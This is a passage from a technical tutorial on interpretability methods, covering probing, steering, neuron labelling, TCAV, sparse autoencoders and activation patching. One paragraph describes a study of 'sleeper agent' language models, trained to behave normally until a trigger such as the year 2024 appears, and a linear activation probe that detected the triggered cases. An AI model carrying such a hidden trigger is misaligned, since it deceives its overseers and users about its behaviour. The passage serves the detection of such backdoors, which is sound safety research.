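It then trains another probe on what is left, removes that direction too, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Removing enough directions would damage any network, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. They applied this to BERT's last layer and left the word to be predicted visible in the input, which is why BERT's accuracy is 94% before any directions are removed.

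| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (commonest label) | BERT's word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Parts of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
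| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Probes could find the start and end of phrases quite well, yet BERT predicted words slightly better after this information was removed. Coarse parts of speech are the clearest case of information that BERT uses, because removing them lowered its accuracy by 32 points, while removing random dimensions lowered it by about 4. The drop for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than its size suggests, because removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors at random was nearly as destructive.

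Elazar and colleagues also removed information from earlier layers and found that a concept can matter most at a layer where probing accuracy does not stand out. Coarse parts of speech were decodable with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing them did the most harm at layer 11. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could decode parts of speech accurately only in the later layers. Phrase boundaries, which seemed useless in the last layer, had some effect in the middle layers in this setting.

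The erasure removes only the information a linear probe can find, and later layers can sometimes rebuild it. It can also remove other information. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the test on three properties, and for two of them random removal did more harm than the original method. Mean projection removes the directions along which the class averages differ, and LEACE is a related method that aims to change the activations as little as possible. Both passed the comparison with random removal on all three properties. Barez and colleagues point out that even after clean removal, unchanged behaviour doesn't prove that the network didn't use the information, because there may be a second copy elsewhere.

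### "Red square", or "red" and "square"

Probing for a combined concept has a further problem. Suppose a layer contains one number r, which is 1 for red shapes and 0 for blue ones, and another number s, which is 1 for squares and 0 for circles. Nothing in the layer stands for the combination, but a linear probe for "red square" with the rule r + s > 1.5 is always right:

| Picture | r | s | r + s | "Red square"? |
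|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| Red circle | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| Blue circle | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |

The probe's threshold computed the "and". For the same reason, a successful probe for "wheel with side window" wouldn't distinguish Network B, which computes that combination, from Network A, which doesn't.

A harder test is to train the probe only on red squares and blue circles, in equal numbers, and hold out the other two combinations. If the layer's activations are just a colour part plus a shape part, then the score z = w·h + b of any linear probe satisfies

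z(red square) + z(blue circle) = z(red circle) + z(blue square)

Training places the boundary midway between the two kinds of training picture, so the left side is zero. The two held-out scores must therefore add up to zero, and the probe can't clearly reject both. In practice, it detects whichever property is stronger. If the layer also has a third number that is 1 only for red squares, the trained probe weights all three numbers equally and sets its threshold at 1.5. Both held-out pictures score 1, so the probe correctly rejects them. Passing this test is therefore evidence for something beyond separate colour and shape. Failing it is less informative, because strong features for colour and shape could outweigh a weak "red square" feature.

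Another test keeps all four combinations and trains a linear probe to separate red squares and blue circles from the other two. If the layer represents colour and shape in separate parts, the probe can't do this perfectly, because the left side of the equation would have to be positive and the right side negative. The best possible accuracy is then 75%. Clearly higher accuracy shows that the layer mixes colour and shape somehow, but an untrained network may mix them too, so it should be the comparison. The black/white labels in Othello have the same structure, since a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd move or "yours" on an even one. A linear probe can't compute this from "mine" and "odd" alone, but a nonlinear probe can.

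Held-out combinations can also test the opposite idea, that the layer represents colour and shape separately. If it does, a probe for "orange" trained without any orange squares should still recognise them. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if the layer represents each combination as the sum of its parts, a linear classifier needs only two combinations for each value of a concept. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 combinations in training are enough for the other 80. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) adds that, for concepts with two values, ordinary training reliably finds such a classifier if the directions for different concepts are also perpendicular. The choice of held-out combinations affects how hard the test is. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in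 Visual Generative Models?* (Farid, Sahay and colleagues, 2025), a study of image generators, separates combinations that differ from the nearest training example in one property from those that differ in two, and treats the second kind as more informative.

### Steering with a probe's direction

If a probe's direction really carries a concept, pushing the activations along it should change the output accordingly. Nanda and colleagues tried this on Othello-GPT. To turn a disc from "yours" into "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" at that tile to the activations at every layer:

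h′ = h + αw

where α sets the strength of the push. They then worked out the N moves that would be legal on the altered board, took the network's top N predictions, and counted the false and missing moves. Without the push, there were 2.72 errors on average over 1,000 cases. With it there were 0.10, and when they erased a disc instead of flipping it, there were 0.02. Li and colleagues had achieved much the same with their nonlinear probe, even on boards that no legal game could produce.

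This is strong evidence that the network uses the board, but it may have other ways to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues could often decode the correct moves from an earlier layer than the complete board. The directions seem fairly robust. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained networks on games with different rules, and directions from a probe for one set of rules steered play under another set almost as well as that set's own directions.

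Successful steering doesn't show that the network represents the concept as a single thing. In Network B, the probe for "glass" gives negative weights to the two units that equal 1 − b and 1 − c. Network B never computes "glass", but lowering both units on a picture with a wheel and no glass raises the car score from 0 to 1, because it changes the evidence for the side window and the windscreen together.

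Results are less clear for other networks that play board games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) searched for sequences of moves that lead a network to predict an illegal move. Sequences chosen to confuse the board probe did not do this effectively, and the probe's board matched the true board better than the network's own moves did. Training the network and the probe together hardly improved the network's play. The network seemed to make little use of the board that the probe decoded.

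In language models too, steering can fail on a concept that a probe can decode. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that probes could detect errors in medical answers, but adding a fixed direction to the residual stream didn't correct them. It also cites tool-using agents that failed to act even though their activations predicted the need for an action with an AUROC of 99%. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) offers an explanation, based on 24 pairs of contrasting concepts. A language model's last step, which turns the residual stream into scores for words, is nearly linear, so adding a direction changes the answer only to the extent that the direction points towards the right words. A layer can hold a concept in a form that doesn't yet point towards those words, in which case steering has no effect.

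The directions a probe relies on may also differ from those that drive the model's answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026), a student-led preprint, split a probe for true and false statements into features from a sparse autoencoder. When features were chosen partly by how active they were, removing them changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as removing the features closest to the probe's direction. In models that handle both images and text, *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) found that steering an object's attributes with a trained probe sometimes changed what the model called the object. Steering with a direction taken from the model's own language decoder changed the object's name a quarter as often.

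A vector can also steer a model's behaviour even when a readout fails to decode it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied vectors that make a language model carry out a task, such as naming the category a word belongs to. Some of them worked more than 90% of the time, but translating them into words with the model's own output layer gave nonsense. A trained probe might still have recognised the task, so the result shows only that this readout failed.

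Decoding is enough for a monitor that has to flag a behaviour but needn't explain it. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears, such as a mention of the year 2024. The detector was a direction in activation space, the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no" answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. It picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%, though none of its training examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues suspect that the triggered activations lie so far from the normal ones that many other directions would have worked as well, so the high score doesn't show that this direction represents danger.

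## Matching neurons and directions to concepts

A probe starts with a concept and searches a layer for it. Other methods start with a neuron or a direction and search for a concept that describes it, which is useful when researchers don't yet know what the network has learned.

### Overlap with labelled regions

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, names neurons in image networks by comparing where each neuron is active with where labelled things appear. It needs a collection of photographs in which people have labelled the pixels with concepts such as "water", "wheel" or "blue". As Mu and Andreas (2020) describe it in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, the procedure has four steps:

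1. Run the network on every photograph, record the neuron's map of activations and enlarge it to the size of the photograph.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of these activations exceed across the whole collection, and mark the pixels above it.
3. For each concept, compare the marked pixels N with the pixels C that carry the concept's label, using intersection over union:

IoU(N, C) = |N ∩ C| / |N ∪ C|

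4. Give the neuron the name of the concept with the highest IoU.

The score is 1 if the two sets of pixels coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. Pixels that belong to only one set lower the score, so a concept that covers most of every photograph scores poorly.

A single label can be misleading. In a network trained to recognise scenes, Network Dissection gave unit 106 the label "bullring". Mu and Andreas found that the neuron responds to sports fields in general, except football fields. The collection has no label for that, so "bullring" was the closest match, with an IoU of 0.05.

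### Searching for a formula

Mu and Andreas extended the search to formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The example below shows how this can help. It has three concepts and a neuron that is active in three of six image regions. The names are invented, but the pattern of ones and zeros comes from La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | IoU |
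|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| Round | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
| Metal | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| Round AND black | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Metal AND NOT round | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (Metal AND NOT round) OR black | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

"Black" is the best single concept. "Round AND black" is better because it leaves out region 4, and the formula in the last row is better still.

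With 1,105 concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all. Mu and Andreas used beam search, which builds formulas one concept at a time and keeps only the ten best at each step. This can miss the best formula. In the example, a search that kept only one formula per step would choose "round AND black", and adding "metal" to that doesn't improve it. The search could reach the best formula only through "metal AND NOT round", which it would have dropped because that formula scores only 1/3.

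La Rosa and Gilpin's method is guaranteed to find the best formula up to a given length, as long as each step adds one new concept. For each partial formula, it calculates an upper limit on the score of any extension and discards the partial formula if this limit is below the best score found so far. They report that when the concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas found by beam search were not the best available. So far they have applied the method only to convolutional networks.

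Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of the scene network. Allowing formulas of up to ten concepts raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. For the "bullring" neuron, it rose from 0.05 to 0.17. They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 88 had learned a meaningful combination of concepts:

- 50 responded to a group of related concepts, such as kinds of tower
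- 28 responded to something coherent for which the collection had no label (one was described as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which all have vertical rails)
- 10 responded to a narrower version of a labelled concept, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue"

The other 40 were polysemantic.

These formulas are still rough descriptions. If a formula covers as many pixels as the neuron's marked region, an IoU of 0.099 means that it overlaps only about 18% of that region. The formulas also describe only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations, and the neuron may respond to other things at lower values.

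A network can be less accurate when its easily described neurons are active. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that takes two sentences and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The concepts were mostly words and parts of speech. One neuron was active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't, and it made the network more likely to predict "contradiction". Such rules are too crude for the task. The better a formula fitted a neuron, the less accurate the network was when that neuron was active (a correlation of −0.60). In the scene network, the correlation was positive (0.31).

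### What a formula leaves open

A formula that describes when a neuron is active does not show how the network computes that activity. "Wheel AND (side window OR windscreen)" and "(wheel AND side window) OR (wheel AND windscreen)" mark the same pixels, so they have the same IoU for every neuron. The first formula matches how Network A is built and the second matches how Network B is built, but IoU can't be used to choose between them.

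The concepts in a formula may not exist in the network. A neuron described as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" could respond directly to the colour and texture of muddy water, with no detector for "blue" in earlier layers. To find out, a researcher would have to look at the weights leading into the neuron, or alter earlier activations.

The result also depends on the chosen set of concepts. Someone who read "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" without looking at the pictures would probably call the neuron polysemantic. A larger set of concepts would help, and other models can now produce the annotations, but no set covers everything a network might represent.

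### TCAV: a concept defined by examples

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues let users define their own concepts with example pictures, which need no labels on individual pixels. Their method is called TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors. To test whether stripes matter to a network's score for "zebra", it works as follows:

1. Collect pictures of striped things (around 30 can be enough) and a set of random pictures.
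2. Record the activations of one layer for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, scaled to length 1. This is the same kind of direction that a linear probe finds.
3. For each zebra picture x, compute how fast the zebra score changes as the activations move along v. If f(x) is the layer's activation vector and h is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, this is

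S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.
5. Repeat the procedure with new random pictures, typically 500 times, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

The last step is necessary because any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. A meaningful concept should give consistent scores across the repetitions, so Kim and colleagues discard concepts whose scores can't be distinguished from 0.5. The concepts that passed include stripes for zebras, red for fire engines and huskies for dogsleds. In an experiment with captioned pictures, where the right answer was approximately known, TCAV also tracked it closely.

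Like a probe, TCAV tests whether a concept can be decoded, but it also measures whether the output responds to the concept's direction. As with steering, this response doesn't show that the network represents the concept as one thing. Moving along a probe's "glass" direction can raise the car score in both Network A and Network B, so TCAV would correctly classify both as sensitive to glass, even though only Network A computes it.

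The method also inherits a weakness of gradients. In Network A, S(x) is zero whenever the wheel evidence is weaker than the glass evidence. If that happened in 70% of car pictures, the TCAV score would be 0.3. A user might conclude that glass counts against "car", although more glass never lowers this network's output. Exact zeros like this are less likely in large networks, but the score still depends only on the sign of S(x), not on how strongly the output responds. The t-test doesn't measure that strength either. If scores vary between repetitions with a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 repetitions differs significantly from 0.5.

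The example pictures may also share more than the intended concept. Sorting pictures by a direction helps check what it has picked up. When Kim and colleagues used a direction built from pictures of CEOs to sort pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits. For closely related concepts, such as dotted and striped, they suggest training the classifier on one against the other, so that the direction captures the difference between them.

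### Finding concepts without labels

Feature visualisation is another way to check a direction. It starts with a random image and changes the pixels step by step to increase the activation of a neuron or direction. Olah and colleagues used such images to examine the cat-and-car neuron. Kim and colleagues applied the technique to their concept vectors for knitted texture, corgis and huskies, and the resulting patterns resembled the intended concepts. A person still has to choose which directions to visualise and name what each image shows.

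Matrix factorisation finds candidate directions automatically. Put the activations of a layer into a table A, with one row per neuron and one column per input, and approximate it as a product of two smaller tables:

A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z is a feature, a group of neurons that tend to be active together. Each column of Y lists how much of each feature is needed to rebuild one input's activations. The entries of Y can't be negative, so features can only be added, which tends to separate an input into parts. In images, factorisation has isolated parts such as eyes and noses. CRAFT (concept recursive activation factorization for explainability, 2023) is one method of this kind.

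Shafran, Geiger and Geva applied a version of this to the MLP blocks of language models in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025). Their version allows negative values in Z and keeps only the largest entries of each feature, so each feature involves few neurons.

The number of features affects what factorisation finds. Suppose three neurons have activations (5, 2, 0) for "Monday" and (5, 0, 2) for "Tuesday". With two features, factorisation can reproduce both sets of activations exactly. With only one, the best approximation is (5, 1, 1) for both days, which amounts to a feature for "day of the week".

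Shafran and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. They factorised activations from sentences about units of time, then repeatedly factorised the resulting features into fewer features. Features for single days merged into groups such as "weekend" and then into "day of week". The features for the seven days shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. To test what these groups do, they gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that", amplified one group at a time and measured the change in the model's scores for the names of the days.

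| Amplified neurons | Change for that day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Wednesday only | +2.5 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Friday only | +1.3 | −2.9 to −1.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |
| Sunday only | +2.6 | −2.0 to −0.4 |
| Shared core | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven days | |

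The shared neurons promote every day of the week, while each day's own neurons promote that day and mostly suppress the others. This is fairly good evidence that "Monday" is made of a general part and a specific part, at least in its effect on the output. The evidence comes from one prompt and artificially amplified neurons, so it doesn't show how much GPT-2 relies on this division in ordinary text. It also covers neurons within only one layer and doesn't show how earlier layers produce those neurons' activations.

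### Sparse autoencoders

Shafran and colleagues extracted at most 400 features from a layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can extract tens of thousands, which matters if the layer stores its features in superposition. An SAE is a small network trained on the activation vectors h of one layer. It first computes a long list of feature activations z and then rebuilds h from them:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

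ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, usually scaled to length 1. Training minimises the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstructed vector. The second penalises active features, so the SAE learns to use only a few for each input. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate reconstruction. After training, a person or a language model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and names the feature.

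The penalty also makes feature activations too small. If an activation vector has strength a along a feature's direction, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives a feature activation of z = a − λ/2. Newer designs such as TopK SAEs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest feature activations for each input. A transcoder is a related network that predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input.

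Absorption is a more serious problem for finding composed concepts. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that stays inactive on the word "short" because a more specific feature for "short" is active instead. Absorption can lower the training loss. Suppose the activation vector for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the rest of the word. Reconstructing it from two features, each with strength 1, adds 2λ to the loss. A single feature pointing along the sum reconstructs it equally well with a strength of √2, which adds only about 1.41λ.

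By the same arithmetic, an SAE with room in its dictionary can reduce its loss by learning a feature for "red square", even if the layer represents colour and shape entirely separately. Finding such a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network itself combines the two.

In a related effect called feature splitting, one feature of a small SAE becomes several in a larger one. A feature for "bank" might split usefully into "investment bank" and "river bank", or less usefully into several features that respond to the word in any context. Critics say splitting suggests that the features depend on the size of the dictionary. Shafran and colleagues reply that it may reflect how networks build specific concepts out of shared groups of neurons, as with the days of the week. Their factorisation shows the reverse, with specific features merging as the number of features falls. The two explanations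 are compatible, since a layer could have this structure while the SAE's loss determines how finely the dictionary divides it.

Researchers can partly address absorption by training a probe for "starts with S" and looking for words on which the probe responds strongly but the feature doesn't. Instability is harder to deal with. According to Barez and colleagues, two SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often share fewer than half their features. Common, clear features and broad groups of related features are more stable.

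### Do SAEs recover the right features?

Nobody knows the correct list of features in a real network, so Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They made the activations from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common. Rare directions contribute little to the average error, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found them.

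Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared them with versions in which part of the SAE was random. One version froze the feature directions at their random starting values. Another froze the encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. The third allowed the directions to move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of the start. These baselines scored almost as well as fully trained SAEs:

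| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted edits of the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The results show that a good score on these measures doesn't guarantee a good dictionary, but the baselines are less random than they sound. Even when the directions are frozen, the SAE learns when to activate each one, and the interpretability score depends mostly on that. In the third version, a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. That can give it a cosine similarity of 0.6 to a direction it was originally perpendicular to, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

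### The same analysis on random networks

Another control randomises the language model instead of the SAE, as Adebayo and colleagues did with image classifiers to test heatmaps. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most. Given only that description, it then judged whether highlighted words in other texts activated the feature.

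For the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. Someone who saw only these scores could easily conclude that a random network was full of interpretable concepts. The gap was wider for small models, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference between trained and random weights. In chess-playing networks, SAEs likewise found much more meaningful structure when the network was trained.

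The descriptions of features in a random network may well be accurate. Such a network gives each word a fairly consistent vector, so an SAE can learn a feature for "serendipitous" and a language model can describe it correctly. In a further control, Heap and colleagues replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance, which supports this explanation.

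Heap and colleagues also found a measure that does separate trained from random networks. For each feature, they calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose with depth, which suggests more abstract features in later layers. In random networks, it stayed low. This is only a rough measure of abstraction, because a feature that responds to eight unrelated words also scores 3.

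*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the random-network control into a statistical test. Run the same analysis on the trained network and on B random ones, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value just below 0.05, if the trained network beats them all. The paper applies the test to probes, with 100 random networks each time. Probes for whether a film review was positive did much better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on random versions of BERT at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed the test only at the middle layers. A third experiment measured how well a probe could predict a place's location from its name. The probe explained about 45% of the variation in coordinates using only the word vectors at the model's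 input, and 38% after those vectors had passed through random layers. The trained model did better than this by its final layers.

The control measures what training added. A layer can fail the test and still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the words and random layers preserve it. Which random network to use depends on the claim. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the later layers tests whether training those layers added anything.

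### When a plain probe is enough

An SAE may be the wrong tool if the researcher already has a concept in mind. Barez and colleagues recommend considering probes and other supervised methods in that case, because an SAE isn't trained to devote one feature to that concept. With absorption, for example, a feature for "starts with S" misses words that a probe would catch. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites work by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) as evidence that SAE features often fail to generalise to new data.

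The usual reply is that SAEs are meant for discovery. A probe can't find a concept that nobody thought to label, but an SAE can suggest one. A researcher can then test that concept with a probe on new examples.

Shafran and colleagues also compared SAEs with other methods for changing a model's behaviour. They steered Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B towards particular concepts and had a language model judge how well the generated text expressed them. Features from factorisation scored higher than SAE features at every layer tested, and often matched or beat a simple supervised method that subtracts the average activation on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. The researchers scored each feature by its best result over several strengths and both signs, so the scores show what a feature can do under favourable settings. They also cite causal evaluations, including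 the MIB benchmark, in which SAE features often failed to improve on other units of analysis.

Barez and colleagues recommend testing any feature with three checks that don't rely on its name. Removing the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the concept, and neither change should affect much else.

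## Changing hidden activations: patching and ablation

Amnesic probing removes a direction from a network's activations, and steering adds one. Activation patching replaces an activation with the value it had in another run of the same network. If the inputs to the two runs differ in only one respect, such as which landmark a sentence mentions, a change in the output is evidence that the replaced activation carries that difference to later layers.

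### One replacement at a time

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure. For example, the clean prompt might be "The Colosseum is in", which a language model continues with "Rome", and the corrupted prompt might be "The Louvre is in", which it continues with "Paris".

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save (cache) its activations.
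2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its saved value, for example the output of one MLP block at the last token. Later layers compute as usual from the new value.
4. Measure how far the output moved from "Paris" towards "Rome".
5. Repeat for every layer and position of interest.

The usual measure is the logit difference. Logits are the scores that a language model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities, so here the difference is LD = logit("Rome") − logit("Paris"). Dividing by the gap between the two unpatched runs gives a normalised effect:

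effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

An effect of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. If LD is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the effect is 6/8 = 0.75.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that work against the right answer. Probabilities are harder to interpret. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 or by 40 percentage points, depending on its starting value. The logit difference can also mislead, because a corrupted run strongly favours the wrong answer. A patch that merely damages the model can lower that answer's logit, which raises the logit difference and looks like a partial restoration. Heimersheim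 and Nanda therefore advise checking each logit separately as well.

The choice of prompts limits what an experiment can find. Patching between prompts about the Colosseum and the Louvre can locate activations that carry information about the landmark, but not those that carry information about the language, because both prompts are in English. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would be the right comparison for finding those.

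### Restoring a value and breaking one

Patching can go in two directions. Denoising puts a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts a corrupted activation into the clean run to test whether the clean one was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different results. If a component needs two inputs together, noising either one stops the behaviour, but denoising only one does not restore it. The reverse holds if either input is enough, since denoising one then restores the behaviour and noising only one leaves it intact.

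The two car networks show both patterns. The clean input is a = 1, b = 0.8 and c = 0.2, and both networks output 0.8 for it. The corrupted input is (0, 0, 0), and both output 0. On the clean input, glass in Network A is m = max(b, c) = 0.8. In Network B, "wheel with side window" is p = min(a, b) = 0.8 and "wheel with windscreen" is q = min(a, c) = 0.2.

| Patched value | Output after denoising | Output after noising |
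|---|---|---|
| Network A: glass (m) | 0 | 0 |
| Network A: wheel (a) | 0 | 0 |
| Network A: glass and wheel | 0.8 | 0 |
| Network B: wheel with side window (p) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Network B: wheel with windscreen (q) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Network B: p and q | 0.8 | 0 |

Restoring m leaves Network A's output at min(0, 0.8) = 0, because the output also depends on the wheel. Restoring p and q raises Network B's output to max(0.8, 0.2) = 0.8, because both values already include the wheel. Patching therefore distinguishes the two networks, even though integrated gradients and SHAP give them identical scores for every picture.

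Network B's second layer receives only p and q, so patching both always restores the output, as patching any complete layer would. Patching both glass and wheel does the same in Network A. The informative rows are the ones for single values, where p alone is sufficient but m alone isn't.

A researcher who didn't know what m and p stand for could patch the first-layer units one by one. In Network A, restoring any single unit leaves the output at 0. In Network B, restoring ReLU(a) alone gives an output of 1, which is more than the clean 0.8, because the other units, which normally subtract the missing glass evidence, are still at 0. These results show that the networks differ inside, but the overshoot also shows that a patch can put a network in a state that neither input produces.

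The table also shows why a null result is hard to interpret. In Network A, restoring m doesn't change the output, even though m holds all the information about glass that the second layer receives. This is a counterexample to the rule in *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction for non-experts, that if the output doesn't change, "the relevant information was encoded elsewhere".

### Ablation

Ablation needs no second prompt. It overwrites an activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs, to see what breaks. Mueller and colleagues describe patching and ablation with one formula from causal mediation analysis, a method for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. If F is the output measure and z is an activation in the run on input x, the effect is

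F(x) − F(x | do(z = z₂))

where "do" means that the researcher sets z to z₂ and lets everything after it follow. Noising takes z₂ from a corrupted run, zero ablation uses 0, and mean ablation uses an average.

The choice of replacement value can change the result a lot. If the average value of glass over many pictures is 0.5, mean ablation of m lowers Network A's output from 0.8 to 0.5, while zero ablation lowers it to 0. Zero is usually an arbitrary value for an activation, and later layers may depend on the average. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for patching models that score answers, warns that zero ablation pushes activations outside their normal range by construction. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching between prompts in most situations because it keeps activations closer to normal and lets the researcher choose which difference to test.

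### Following one connection at a time

Patching a component affects everything that comes after it, so the result doesn't show which later component used the change. Heimersheim and Nanda give an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". In denoising, restoring the neuron alone would bring "Prize" back, because its clean value already includes the head's contribution. Restoring the head alone wouldn't, because "Peace" is still missing, so denoising would miss the head.

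Path patching tests the connection between a sender, such as the head, and a chosen receiver, such as the neuron. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it for connections between attention heads:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a changed one, and save the activations.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the changed prompt. Freeze every other attention head at its original value, and record what the receiver would now compute.
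3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's activation with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond normally.

With the other heads frozen, the change can reach the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLP blocks. If the output changes, the sender affects it through this receiver without relying on another head.

### A circuit for completing "John gave a drink to"

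Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The model scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% on the same task, perhaps because it used different prompts or stricter scoring.

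GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. At every token, a head forms a query and compares it with a key for each token so far. It then copies information, called a value, mainly from the tokens whose keys best match the query. Wang and colleagues name heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For the changed prompts, they replaced the names with three unrelated ones. Path patching from each head directly to the logits showed that heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 contributed most to the right answer. On average, 59% of these heads' attention went to "Mary". To check that these heads copy names, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

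The next step was to find which heads affect the queries of these "name movers", then which heads feed those heads, and so on back to the start. The result was a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups.

| Group | Heads | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Mark the word after the first "John" as following "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
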